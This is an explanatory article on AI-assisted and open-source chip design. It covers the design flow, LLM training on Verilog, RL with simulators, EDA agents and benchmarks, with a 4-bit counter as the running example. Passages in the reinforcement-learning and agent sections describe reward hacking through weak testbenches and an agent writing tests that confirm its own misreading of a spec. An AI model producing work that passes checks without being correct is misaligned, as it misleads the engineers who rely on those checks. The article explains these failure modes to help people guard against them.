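# AI-assisted and open-source chip design, and what automating AI hardware development means for safety

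## How a chip is designed and where AI can help

AI-assisted chip design uses machine learning for part of the work of turning an idea for an integrated circuit into a pattern that a factory can manufacture. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers cut chip layouts by hand out of red film. Engineers now simulate, check and lay out chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Language models now also write the code that describes circuits, operate EDA software and help design the processors that AI runs on. Computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so AI that speeds up the development of AI hardware may lead to more capable AI sooner, which could then do more of the design work. Researchers call this kind of loop recursive self-improvement, and it is one reason people concerned with AI safety pay attention to chip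 design.

Chip companies have a simpler motive for automating design, which is that each new chip takes more work. *The EDA Primer*, a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), estimates that chip complexity grows roughly 50% a year while design productivity grows about 20%. At those rates, the effort needed to design a leading chip rises by a quarter every year and doubles in about three years.

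### From specification to code

A project starts with a specification of what the chip must do and of its targets for power, performance and area (PPA), the three quantities engineers usually use to judge an implementation. The next stage is architecture, in which engineers divide the chip into blocks and decide how much memory, arithmetic and wiring each block gets.

A 4-bit counter, a common first exercise for students, goes through the same stages as a processor. Its specification is to add one to a number between 0 and 15 on each tick of a clock, return to 0 after 15, and go to 0 whenever the reset input is on. The architect still has to choose between having each bit trigger the next, which saves gates but makes the bits change one after another, and having all four change on the same tick, as in the version below.

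Engineers write the design in a hardware description language (HDL), a programming language that describes a circuit rather than a sequence of instructions. In Verilog, a widely used HDL, the counter takes a few lines:

```verilog
module counter4 (input clk, input reset, output reg [3:0] count);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) count <= 0;
    else       count <= count + 1;
endmodule
```

Here, `reg [3:0]` stands for four one-bit storage elements called flip-flops. At each rising edge of the clock, they store either zero or their old value plus one. The code describes what data moves between storage elements on each clock tick, which engineers call the register-transfer level (RTL). It doesn't specify gates or positions on the chip.

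Verilog's resemblance to software is misleading. The arrow `<=` means that every flip-flop reads the old values before any of them changes. A counter written with `=` instead works on its own. But if a second block reads the count on the same clock tick, it may get either the old value or the new one in simulation, depending on the order in which the simulator handles events. The manufactured circuit would deliver the old value. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) gives confusing `=` with `<=` as an example of an error that code can contain even when it compiles and passes simulation.

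Design teams write only about 20 to 30% of a modern chip's RTL as new custom logic, according to Wong and colleagues. They reuse or license the rest, such as processor cores from Arm or memory controllers from Synopsys.

### Verification

Verification means showing, by simulation or proof, that a design meets its specification. For simulation, engineers write a testbench, code that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and checks its outputs. The project page *4-Bit Counter* takes a counter like this one through the whole flow with free tools. Its simple testbench holds reset on for 20 nanoseconds, then lets the circuit run for 200. The clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, so the circuit runs for 20 ticks, enough for the count to pass 15 and start again. The testbench only prints the count, so a person has to spot any mistake. Industrial testbenches generate millions of random inputs within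 rules the engineers set and automatically compare the outputs with those of a reference model.

The counter has 16 possible values, and reset is on or off, so 32 cases cover everything it can do. A block with 300 flip-flops has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Engineers therefore measure coverage, the share of code lines, branches and chosen scenarios that their tests have exercised. For selected properties, they also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds in every reachable state, but formal tools run out of capacity on large arithmetic blocks. Wong and colleagues write that most tests finish quickly, but the last 10% can take weeks of targeted work.

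When coverage reaches its target, the team freezes the RTL. Before the chip is made, programmers run their firmware on arrays of FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. These arrays run at about 50 MHz, roughly a thousand times faster than software simulation.

### From code to layout

Synthesis automatically translates RTL into a network of logic gates, using a library of ready-made cells that fit together in rows. On the *4-Bit Counter* page, the open-source program Yosys turns the Verilog into four flip-flops and a few gates, with a total area of 27 square micrometres in a 45-nanometre library. A separate program can then prove that the gates and the RTL behave identically, and engineers repeat this equivalence check after every later transformation.

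Place and route decides where each gate sits on the chip and how the wires run. It also builds the network that carries the clock to every flip-flop. In IHP's *LibreLane*, a tutorial built around an 8-bit counter, the clock network has four buffers feeding eight flip-flops, and the finished die measures 11 micrometres square.

Every signal must arrive within one clock period, and timing closure means changing the design until they all do. The slowest path in the counter leads to the top bit, which changes only when the three lower bits are all 1, so the carry logic must finish before the bit's new value is ready. The counter's clock period is 10 nanoseconds, which is generous. A 5 GHz processor has a period of only 0.2 nanoseconds, and on advanced processes the wires add more delay than the transistors. If a path is too slow, engineers can choose stronger gates, move cells closer together,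 or change the RTL to spread the calculation over two clock cycles.

Synthesis and layout both depend on a process design kit (PDK), a factory's files of rules and components that a design must use to be made there. In the final sign-off, engineers check the layout against the factory's geometric rules, whose manuals can exceed 1,000 pages at advanced nodes. They also compare the drawn wires with the intended circuit and test timing and power supply across the expected range of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation. The 8-bit counter passes the geometric and wiring checks. The team then sends the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

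### Manufacture and first tests

The factory makes a set of masks, which act as stencils for the chip's layers, and processes the wafers through thousands of steps. Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon in one passage and 3 to 4 months for fabrication in another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites 2021 industry figures of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, so the longer range is more likely for a leading-edge chip. Customers can save several weeks by paying for priority.

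Packaging protects the silicon and connects its tiny contacts to the outside. In large AI chips, it also joins several dies, because a lithography machine cannot expose a die larger than 26 by 33 millimetres.

Wang separates three kinds of testing that people often confuse. Bring-up checks whether the design works. For the counter, an engineer would drive its clock, read its four outputs and repeat this at different voltages and temperatures. Production testing checks whether each copy is free of defects. System-level and reliability tests check whether chips keep working under realistic loads, heat and stress. According to Wong and colleagues, the high-temperature run alone takes 72 to 168 hours on average, and up to 1,000 hours for chips used in cars and aircraft. The first version of a chip, which engineers label A0, rarely goes into production.

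### What a leading-edge chip costs

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that bringing a leading-edge design to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. Krishna, Krishna and Chin work at Verkor, a company that builds a chip design agent, and they don't break these figures down. The paper, from March, counts the months to market in one passage and to tape-out in another. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), from May, counts them to tape-out. Manufacturing and testing take months more after tape-out, so anyone who compares a faster project with this baseline needs to know which endpoint applies.

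Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that the consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS) puts the design cost of a large 2-nanometre chip at $725 million, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. IBS assumed a company that builds everything from scratch with traditional tools. Shilov objects that large companies already own much of what they need and that startups license it. The table compares IBS's design costs with the price of a mask set. The older design figures, which are upper limits, come from ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*. The mask prices down to 3 nanometres come from SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, and the 2-nanometre price comes from Verkor.

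| Process | Design cost (IBS) | One set of masks |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | about $40 million | over $1 million |
| 7 nm | $217 million | over $10 million |
| 5 nm | $416 million | no figure |
| 3 nm | $590 million | towards $40 million |
| 2 nm | $725 million | over $30 million |

Verification is the stage with the most estimates, but they measure different things. Krishna and colleagues mention over 50% of total spending, and Wong and colleagues up to 70% of project effort. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 60% of the design cycle. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 participants, found that it takes about half of project time. IBS's figures imply 21% of the total cost, or 37% with software left out. Measurements of how the months outside verification are split are hard to find. Wang models how much faster projects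 might become, using shares that he labels hypothetical.

The counter example shows why a bug found after tape-out is so expensive. Suppose the designer had declared three bits instead of four, so that the count returned to 0 after 7. In simulation, the designer can fix this in a few seconds by editing one digit. After the RTL freeze, the fix requires a formal change order and new equivalence checks. After tape-out, the wrong pattern is in the masks and in every chip made from them. Engineers can sometimes hide the fault with a firmware change, or repair it with spare cells and new masks for the metal layers only. Otherwise they need a full new mask set, another round of verification and another pass through the factory. The delay may cost more than the masks, since Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay in the AI chip market costs billions of dollars.

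Such revisions are normal. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster of Siemens reported that only 5% of survey respondents on custom-chip projects succeeded with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Foster points to several kinds of complexity growing at once. The respondents reported their own results, and Siemens sells verification software.

### What GPU development includes

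A general processor uses much of its area to finish a few streams of instructions quickly. An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI calculations, such as a data-centre GPU (originally a graphics processor) or a custom chip like Google's TPU. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, so an accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units that do the same operation on many numbers at once. Two designs from Verkor show the difference on a small scale. The processor that its agent built for the March paper starts at most one instruction per tick, while the accelerator in the May paper has 5,129 floating-point units.

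A chip's many processing units are useful only if data reaches them in time. Verkor's accelerator therefore sits in front of the memory and stores a language model's working data in compressed form, at less than a quarter of its usual size. Commercial GPUs surround the logic with stacks of fast memory. Wong and colleagues describe AMD's MI455X as having 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies, with stacked memory and high-speed links to other chips.

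"GPU development" can thus refer to any of these jobs:

- architecture, including the number and width of the arithmetic units and the number formats they accept
- circuits, from RTL to hand-made parts such as memory cells and high-speed links
- layout, from the floorplan down to the last wire
- memory, both on the chip and in the stacks beside it
- packaging, with its power supply and cooling
- software, above all the kernels, low-level programs that carry out single operations such as a matrix multiplication on the GPU

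A company can ship a better kernel within days to chips that customers already own, but a better layout has to wait for the next tape-out.

### Open-source hardware

Much of the research on AI and chip design uses material that anyone can download. An instruction set is the list of commands that a processor must be able to carry out, and RISC-V is an open one, so anyone may build a processor for it without a licence. Open designs include complete processor cores and network switches. Among the open tools, Icarus Verilog and Verilator simulate designs, Yosys does synthesis, OpenROAD does place and route, and LibreLane chains the steps together. In 2020 Google and the manufacturer SkyWater released an open PDK for a 130-nanometre process, and kits from GlobalFoundries and IHP followed for processes of similar age. All of these processes are decades behind the leading edge. Google also paid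 for production runs of community designs but has since stopped.

### How AI enters the flow

Numerical optimisers came first. They try many settings or positions, score each result by PPA and move towards the better ones. Zang and colleagues trace them back to algorithms from the 1980s. Later versions that use machine learning include DSO.ai from Synopsys, which tunes the settings of design tools, and Google's AlphaChip, which learned to place large blocks by trial and reward. For the counter, an optimiser might vary how tightly the cells are packed and keep the smallest layout that meets the 10-nanosecond limit, but it could not add a missing reset.

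Language models that write code can draft specifications, RTL, testbenches and the scripts that control EDA tools from a description in English, because all of these are text. Youngman and colleagues call a model in this role a generator. It produces its answer in one pass, and an engineer runs the tools and interprets the results. Text represents geometry badly, so for layout the models mostly write scripts and read reports.

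An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by running tools and reading their output. An agent asked for the counter would write the Verilog and a testbench, run the simulator, detect that the count returns to 0 after 7, correct the width and go on to synthesis. Verkor's agent took a simple processor to a finished layout in this way. Downing (2026) reported in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that all three big EDA companies now sell agents. Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that OpenAI and Synopsys are building a model to operate EDA tools.

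Conventional software still checks what these agents propose and accepts or rejects it, as Downing observes. In *Revolution or Hype* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Leon Stok of IBM explains that sign-off on a chip with billions of transistors demands complete accuracy, and AI models are not precise enough. These checks catch a late signal or a misplaced wire but not a misread specification because, as Wang warns, an assistant can build to one interpretation of a requirement and then write tests that confirm it. An agent told only to "count to 15" might build a counter that stops there, test that it stops, and pass every check, even if the designer wanted something else.

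## Training language models on hardware code

A general-purpose language model learns some Verilog from the web pages and code repositories in its training data, usually enough to write a 4-bit counter. Developers improve its ability to write hardware code in up to four steps. They collect and filter hardware code, continue pretraining the model on that code, fine-tune it on specifications paired with circuits, and then train it further on its own attempts, using scores from a compiler, simulator or synthesis tool.

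Most of this work is recent. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, selected 102 papers for review: one from 2020, none from 2021 or 2022, 6 from 2023, 29 from 2024 and 66 from 2025 up to September. They describe the task as a function f_θ: D → V, which turns a description D into Verilog code V. Training changes θ, the model's parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Yang and colleagues say this task is harder than writing software partly because a synthesis tool must be able to turn the code into gates. Plenty of valid Verilog can't be turned into gates, such as the timed delays in a testbench.

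### Why training data is scarce

Chip companies keep their RTL secret because competitors could copy it. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, calls data and reusable design blocks the main barrier in the field. EDA companies sell the tools, but chip companies keep the knowledge of how each chip turned out and most of the design experience.

Developers outside those companies rely on public repositories, textbooks and open-source processor cores. VeriGen, an early project led by researchers at New York University and published in 2023, combined about 50,000 Verilog files from GitHub with text from 70 textbooks. The collection came to only about 400 megabytes.

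Much of the public code is also repetitive. Students upload the same exercises every year, and many repositories contain copies of the same few processors. A model that sees a file hundreds of times may memorise it, and if copies end up in both the training data and the test, the test score will be too high. The code also includes unfinished homework, files that don't compile, and long lists of gates generated by synthesis tools. Few public files come with a testbench good enough to show that the circuit works.

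Licences are another problem. If a repository has no licence, its author keeps all rights to the code, and some open licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. Courts haven't settled how these rules apply to a model's output. This uncertainty is a problem for chip companies because they can't remove a copied block from chips they have already made.

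The VeriGen team kept files that contained at least one complete module, and removed near-duplicates and very long files. Developers can also run every file through a compiler or a synthesis tool. This is an easy way to remove broken code, but it misses code that compiles and behaves incorrectly, such as a counter that returns to 0 after 7 when it should keep counting. It also misses flaws that an attacker has planted. Each filter shrinks an already small collection, so developers have to decide how much mediocre code to accept for the sake of variety.

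### Continued pretraining

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Continued pretraining trains them further in the same way on text from one field. After `count <= count +`, for example, the model should give `1` a high probability. If it doesn't, the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly.

*chipforge-llm*, a small project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows the scale at which an individual can train a model on hardware code. Its developer took a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and trained it on 36,321 Verilog modules, going through the set twice, with two data-centre GPUs. The method, LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here about 4.5 million, or 0.015% of the total. After training, the model predicted about 89% of tokens correctly. Its average error, or loss,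 was 0.42 on the training modules and 0.43 on modules held back for evaluation, so there is little sign that it had merely memorised the training set. A loss of 0.43 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token was about 65%.

These figures measure how well the model imitates Verilog, not whether its circuits work. The counter in the previous section has roughly 50 tokens. A model that writes `count - 1` instead of `count + 1` produces a counter that counts down instead of up, but it still gets all but one token right, or about 98%.

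VeriGen used the same kind of training on CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters. On the team's own test problems, the resulting model produced functionally correct code more often than GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, by about 1%, and it improved on the original CodeGen by much more. This was an early sign that training on a few hundred megabytes of text could help a modest open model match a commercial one in a narrow field.

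For ChipNeMo, also from 2023, Nvidia researchers continued training Meta's Llama 2 models on about 24 billion tokens, mostly from internal design documents and code that VeriGen lacked. This took less than 1.5% of the computation used for the original pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on example instructions and added a search system for internal documents. The models were meant to help with everyday engineering work: answering engineers' questions, writing scripts for EDA tools, and summarizing bug reports. In Nvidia's evaluation, the 70-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4 on the first two tasks and came close on the third. Nobody outside Nvidia can repeat the experiment with the same data.

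### Pairing code with descriptions

A model trained only on Verilog is good at continuing Verilog code. To make it follow requests, developers fine-tune it on English specifications paired with circuits that meet them. Public repositories contain few such pairs, since most code has brief comments or none.

Developers can ask another language model to write the missing descriptions. This costs little, but the descriptions tend to leave out details. Suppose the model describes the counter as one that "counts from 0 to 15 and has a reset". The original code resets the counter on the next clock tick, but a reader could just as well build one that resets immediately. A model trained on this pair would learn to guess details missing from the description.

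Developers can catch the omission with a round trip, in which a model writes new code from the description alone and a testbench compares the new circuit with the original. If the testbench switches reset on between two clock ticks, the outputs differ and the developers discard the description-code pair. However, an accurate description of a faulty circuit still passes, because both versions contain the same fault. The check also biases the data towards easy examples, because a pair passes only if the model can already build the circuit.

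Other teams generate the circuits too. In CraftRTL, from 2024, Nvidia researchers used programs to generate problems about truth tables, state diagrams and waveforms, along with solutions that were correct by construction. They also inserted typical mistakes into working code to train a model to repair them. This kind of synthetic data is plentiful and has no licence problem of its own, but it covers only the cases the programmer thought of.

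### Reinforcement learning with a simulator

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate one particular solution, although most specifications have many. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training reinforces the ones that earn higher rewards. Hardware design suits reinforcement learning well because simulators and synthesis tools can score a circuit without a human.

*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) describes one of the best-known projects of this kind. The developers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked examples that included the reasoning as well as the code, a step called distillation. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems selected with automatically generated testbenches. The model matched or beat DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, on two standard sets of Verilog problems, and it did better when allowed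 to reason longer before answering. The result shows that a reliable automatic check can let a small model match a much larger one, at least on short, self-contained modules like those in the tests.

Many such projects score attempts relative to one another, a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 as group relative policy optimisation. For each specification, the model writes several modules, and the training program computes a score for each:

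score = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 2 of 8 modules for the 4-bit counter pass the testbench and get a reward of 1 each, while the other 6 fail and get 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each passing module therefore scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing module scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The program makes the tokens of the passing modules more likely and those of the failing modules less likely, in proportion to these scores.

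A passing module scores higher when fewer of the others pass, reaching +2.65 if it is the only one of the 8 to pass. If all 8 pass or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, even though it took the same amount of computing. Developers therefore want problems that are moderately difficult for the current model, and they need different problems as the model improves.

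### What a weak testbench teaches

The arithmetic works only if passing means that the circuit is correct. Here is a faulty version of the last line of the counter:

```verilog
    else       count <= {1'b0, count[2:0] + 3'd1};
```

The line adds one to the lower three bits and fixes the top bit at 0, so the count returns to 0 after 7. A testbench that resets the circuit and then checks seven ticks reads the correct values, 1 to 7, because the fault appears on the eighth tick.

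Suppose the training program uses this seven-tick testbench on the same 8 modules. The 2 correct ones pass. Of the 6 wrong ones, 2 contain the faulty line above and 1 stops at 15 instead of returning to 0, so these 3 also pass. The mean reward is now 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each passing module scores +0.77 and each failing one scores −1.29.

| Modules | Score with a full testbench | Score with seven ticks |
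|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1.73 | +0.77 |
| 3 wrong in ways that appear later | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 3 wrong from the start | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The correct modules' scores have fallen by more than half, and training now rewards three faulty modules that it previously penalized. Because three faulty modules pass and only two correct ones do, the total push towards faulty circuits (3 × 0.77) is larger than the push towards correct ones (2 × 0.77). Over many rounds, the model may settle on a faulty version. Once all 8 modules pass, the scores are zero and nothing in the training corrects the fault.

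AI safety researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If a model occasionally produces a faulty circuit that scores well, training makes it more likely to produce similar ones, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

Longer and more varied tests reduce the problem. Running the counter for 16 ticks after the reset would expose both faults, and a second reset mid-run would expose others. For small circuits, developers can replace the testbench with an equivalence check against a reference design. Both approaches assume the reference is correct, and larger blocks have too many states to test fully.

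### Other ways to score a circuit

Before large sets of testbenches were common, some researchers rewarded models for writing code that resembled a reference solution. *Large Language Model for Verilog Generation with Code-Structure-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents VeriSeek, which turns the model's code and the reference into syntax trees, showing how the parts of each program fit together, and compares them. The comparison is designed for Verilog's parallel structure and needs no simulation, which helps where training data is limited. But resemblance is a poor guide to behaviour. The backwards counter has almost the same tree as the correct one, while a correct counter built from individual gates has a very different tree.

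Another difficulty is that a pass-or-fail reward applies to the whole module. If a model reasons well for twenty steps and then gets one bit width wrong, every step is penalized. *StepPRM-RTL* (Vijayaraghavan, Nitsure and colleagues, 2026) scores individual steps with a second model, called a process reward model. It combines this with a search over possible next steps and with training in which the model consults retrieved documents. More frequent feedback should help on longer designs, but the second model can be wrong, whereas a simulator reliably shows what a circuit did on given inputs. *VERIRL* (2025) is another reinforcement-learning system built for Verilog.

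A correct circuit may still be too slow or too large. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a reward for PPA. It divides the reference circuit's power, area and delay by those of the new circuit and multiplies the three ratios:

reward = (P_ref / P_new) × (A_ref / A_new) × (D_ref / D_new)

A tiny constant added to the last denominator prevents division by zero. A circuit with the same area, 10% less power and 20% less delay scores 1 / 0.9 × 1 / 0.8 = 1.39. One that halves the delay and doubles the area scores 1, the same as the reference, although a designer may strongly prefer one of them. To give the engineer a range to choose from, the prompt includes the circuits found so far, their PPA values and a request for a different circuit that is Pareto-optimal. A circuit is Pareto-optimal if no other circuit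 improves on it in one quantity without being worse in another.

This reward makes a good testbench even more important. In the faulty counter above, the top bit is always 0, so the synthesis tool removes its flip-flop, leaving three instead of four. If power and area both fall by a quarter and the delay stays the same, the PPA reward is 1.78. A wrong circuit that passes the tests can score well above the correct one, because leaving out a function is an easy way to save area.

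More realistic tool feedback is also slower. Huxiu points out that a change that looks better after synthesis may not be better after place and route, and that the intermediate feedback can take days. A hypothetical run with 3,000 problems and 8 attempts at each would produce 24,000 circuits. Checking them all on a single machine would take less than 7 hours at one second per simulation, 167 days at ten minutes per synthesis run, and about 66 years at one day per layout. Developers can run many jobs in parallel, but each one occupies a machine and, with commercial tools, usually a licence. This is one reason published training work mostly uses short modules and fast checks.

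### What general models did to the advantage

In 2023, specialised models such as VeriGen and ChipNeMo did well against the general models of the time. General models then improved quickly, partly because their developers also trained them on code with automatic rewards. Yang and colleagues counted 383 uses of general models without Verilog training in the papers they reviewed, and they call this the dominant approach. The count includes models used only for comparison, so it overstates how many researchers built on general models.

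Results from 2026 are clearer. Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that sells chip design agents, released a benchmark of harder tasks. The best agent ran on Claude Fable 5.1, a general model from Anthropic, but scored only 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reports that its models improved the designs of RISC-V processor cores and circuits in its own AI chip, Jalapeño. OpenAI was describing its own product, but the Jalapeño circuits were used in a manufactured chip.

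A small model trained on public Verilog is therefore no longer the obvious choice for someone who wants the best code. Specialised training is still useful because a small model is cheaper to run, can stay on a company's own computers, and can learn from files that no general model has seen. Developers can also apply the same training to a newer, stronger general model, so the two approaches are less opposed than the early comparisons suggest.

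### Fine-tuning, retrieval or tools

A company that wants an assistant for its chip designers has three main options, which it can combine. It can fine-tune a model on its own files. It can leave the model unchanged and use retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages in the company's documents and adds them to the prompt. Or it can connect a general model to tools such as a compiler and simulator so that the model can correct its own mistakes.

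Fine-tuning is best for habits that appear throughout a company's code, such as how its engineers name signals or write scripts for an old internal program, and works badly for exact facts that change. If a factory revises the minimum distance between two wires, a fine-tuned model may keep giving the old value until someone retrains it. With retrieval, an engineer only has to replace the document. Retrieval also makes secrecy easier to manage, because the search program can skip files that a user isn't allowed to read. Once a model has been trained on a design, there is no simple way to hide that design from some of its users. The main weakness of retrieval is that the search may return the wrong page or the manual for another process.

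Tools catch errors that neither method prevents. A model given every manual may still write a counter with the wrong width, and a simulator will expose the error if the tests are good. But each attempt takes time and computing power, and a model that misinterprets the tool's report may change the wrong part of the code.

For most teams, it makes sense to start with a general model, tools and retrieval, and to fine-tune only if the same failures keep recurring. This order needs the least data and lets the team switch to a better model when one appears. Mark Ren's career fits this pattern. He led ChipNeMo at Nvidia, and Pulse 2.0's *Agentrys Raises $24.5 Million* reports that he has since founded Agentrys, whose platform lets chip designers build their own agents. Siemens made a similar choice in February 2026, when, according to Huxiu, it released a toolkit that connects its verification software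 to general coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor.

### Models trained to operate EDA tools

Several companies now train models to use chip design tools as well as to write hardware code. An earlier Synopsys assistant, announced with Microsoft, let engineers ask a general OpenAI model questions in a chat window (Synopsys, 2023). On 30 September 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model meant to run Synopsys' software itself (Synopsys, 2026).

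The trade site Design & Reuse carries the full announcement, *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*. Under a multi-year agreement, OpenAI licenses Synopsys' tools to develop the model, and the companies share the revenue. Engineers would give the model's agents a goal, such as closing timing or reducing power, and review the result. The companies said they had begun early work with leading chip companies, but gave no test results, release date or price.

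They also didn't describe the training. The licence suggests that it will resemble the reinforcement learning described above, with longer tasks. To fix a slow path, for example, a model might read a timing report, choose a stronger gate, run the tool again and find that the change has made another path too slow. The reward would depend on the final reports. A model needs thousands of such attempts, and a developer without enough licences for the tools can't run them.

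The announcement says that customer data is encrypted and isn't used for training. This protects customers' designs but leaves open where realistic designs for training will come from. Huxiu doubts that a model company and an EDA company can close this loop without the chip companies. It also describes startups that sell model developers training environments that include tasks, tools and scoring.

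Downing (2026) reports in *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* that customers can run Cadence's Maestro models on their own computers and train them further on their own designs, while GPT-Synopsys will run on computers that OpenAI hosts. Cadence planned to give selected customers early access in the last quarter of 2026. It claims up to 30% better results than a general model and up to five times the token efficiency. These are a vendor's best cases, but a model that uses fewer tokens could sell because token charges can be large. Huxiu, citing interviews with industry experts, reports that the chip company ADI pays ChipAgents $5 million a year plus a token charge that may rise from under $5 million to around $20 million.

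ChipAgents also has a specialised model, Renoir, which it released on 17 June 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week In Review* lists Renoir's tasks as writing RTL, locating bugs, debugging and turning specifications into code. According to Huxiu, ChipAgents started from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and also trained it to write tests and use tools. The starting model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs less compute to run than its full size suggests. In July, Tolomia (2026) reported that ChipAgents and Nvidia would develop another chip design model together. Nvidia could contribute the kind of internal design data it used for ChipNeMo, though the companies haven't said whether it will.

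## Testing whether a model can design a circuit

A hardware benchmark is a fixed set of design problems with an automatic way to mark the answers. Each problem has a specification in English and usually a fixed list of inputs and outputs, so the same tests work on every answer. The model writes a module, and a program called a test harness compiles it, simulates it and checks its behaviour. Most benchmarks stop there, but a few also run synthesis and measure PPA.

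*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) describes a harness that covers all of these steps with free tools. Verilator checks that the code is valid, and Icarus Verilog simulates it with inputs the model hasn't seen. For most of the 60 problems, a formal tool also checks selected properties over a limited number of clock cycles. Yosys then synthesises the design for SkyWater's open 130-nanometre process, and another program checks its timing. A design that fails any of these checks scores zero.

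The remaining designs get a PPA score, which is the cube root of the product of three ratios used as a reward in the previous section. This score can hide a bad trade-off between area, delay and power. A circuit with a tenth of the reference's area but twice its delay and power scores the cube root of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.36, which looks 36% better than the reference.

### How a design can pass one check and fail the next

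The 4-bit counter can go wrong at each level:

| Version of the counter | Compiles | Counts correctly | Becomes gates | Meets the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last line, `endmodule`, is missing | no | | | |
| Three bits instead of four | yes | no | | |
| Waits 10 nanoseconds with a timed delay and ignores the clock | yes | yes | no | |
| Correct, but needs 0.3 nanoseconds on a 0.2-nanosecond clock | yes | yes | yes | no |

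*Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (Chakravertty, Koshti et al., 2026) measured the gap between the first two levels with three small, older open models. After automatic repairs, 70% of the answers were valid Verilog but only 52% passed simulation, so about a quarter of the valid code behaved incorrectly. *HINT* (2026) gives an example from the last level. An AI-generated controller for SD memory cards was 3% smaller than the original, but its slowest path took 7.18 nanoseconds instead of 5.11, so it would miss timing on a 6-nanosecond clock that the original could meet.

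A harness can also reject a correct design. If a specification requires one result per input but sets no deadline, a circuit that produces each result two ticks later than the reference is valid, but a harness that compares outputs tick by tick will fail it. *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by matching each output to the input that caused it. When the specification does set a deadline, finishing late is a real bug. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows a sorting circuit from a language model that wasted one tick on every pass through the data and finished too late.

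### Counting correct answers

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. Researchers therefore collect several answers to each problem, often five or ten. If c of n answers are correct, they estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

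Suppose a model writes 20 counters and 5 of them work. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. For k = 5, there are 15,504 ways to choose 5 counters, and 3,003 of those choices include no working counter, so pass@5 is 1 − 3,003/15,504 = 0.81.

The same model can thus score 25% on pass@1 and 81% on pass@5. If a tool can check the answers automatically, pass@5 is more useful, because a designer can generate five counters, simulate them all and keep one that passes. Otherwise pass@1 matters more, because an engineer would have to read all five, of which 1.25 are correct on average, and might still pick a wrong one. Real projects often fall between these cases, because the engineer has some tests for a new block but not the complete set that a benchmark supplies.

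Comparing a model's score for one attempt with its score for ten shows whether more attempts help. They help only on problems that the model solves some of the time. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 4.5 Opus on nine modules from open-source processors, and it scored 22%, or two modules, with either one attempt or ten. When it was asked to repair faulty code instead, its score rose from 47% with one attempt to 69% with ten.

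### From exercises to chip projects

The early benchmarks consisted of short exercises, much like homework. Nvidia researchers introduced VerilogEval in 2023. Its second version has 156 problems, and a typical solution is 16 lines long. The second version of RTLLM has 50 designs, with an average of 46 lines. When the second version of VerilogEval came out, the best model, GPT-4o, solved 63% of the problems that start from a specification. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues measured 99.4% on VerilogEval and 98.0% on RTLLM for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with access to design tools. These tests can no longer distinguish between strong models.

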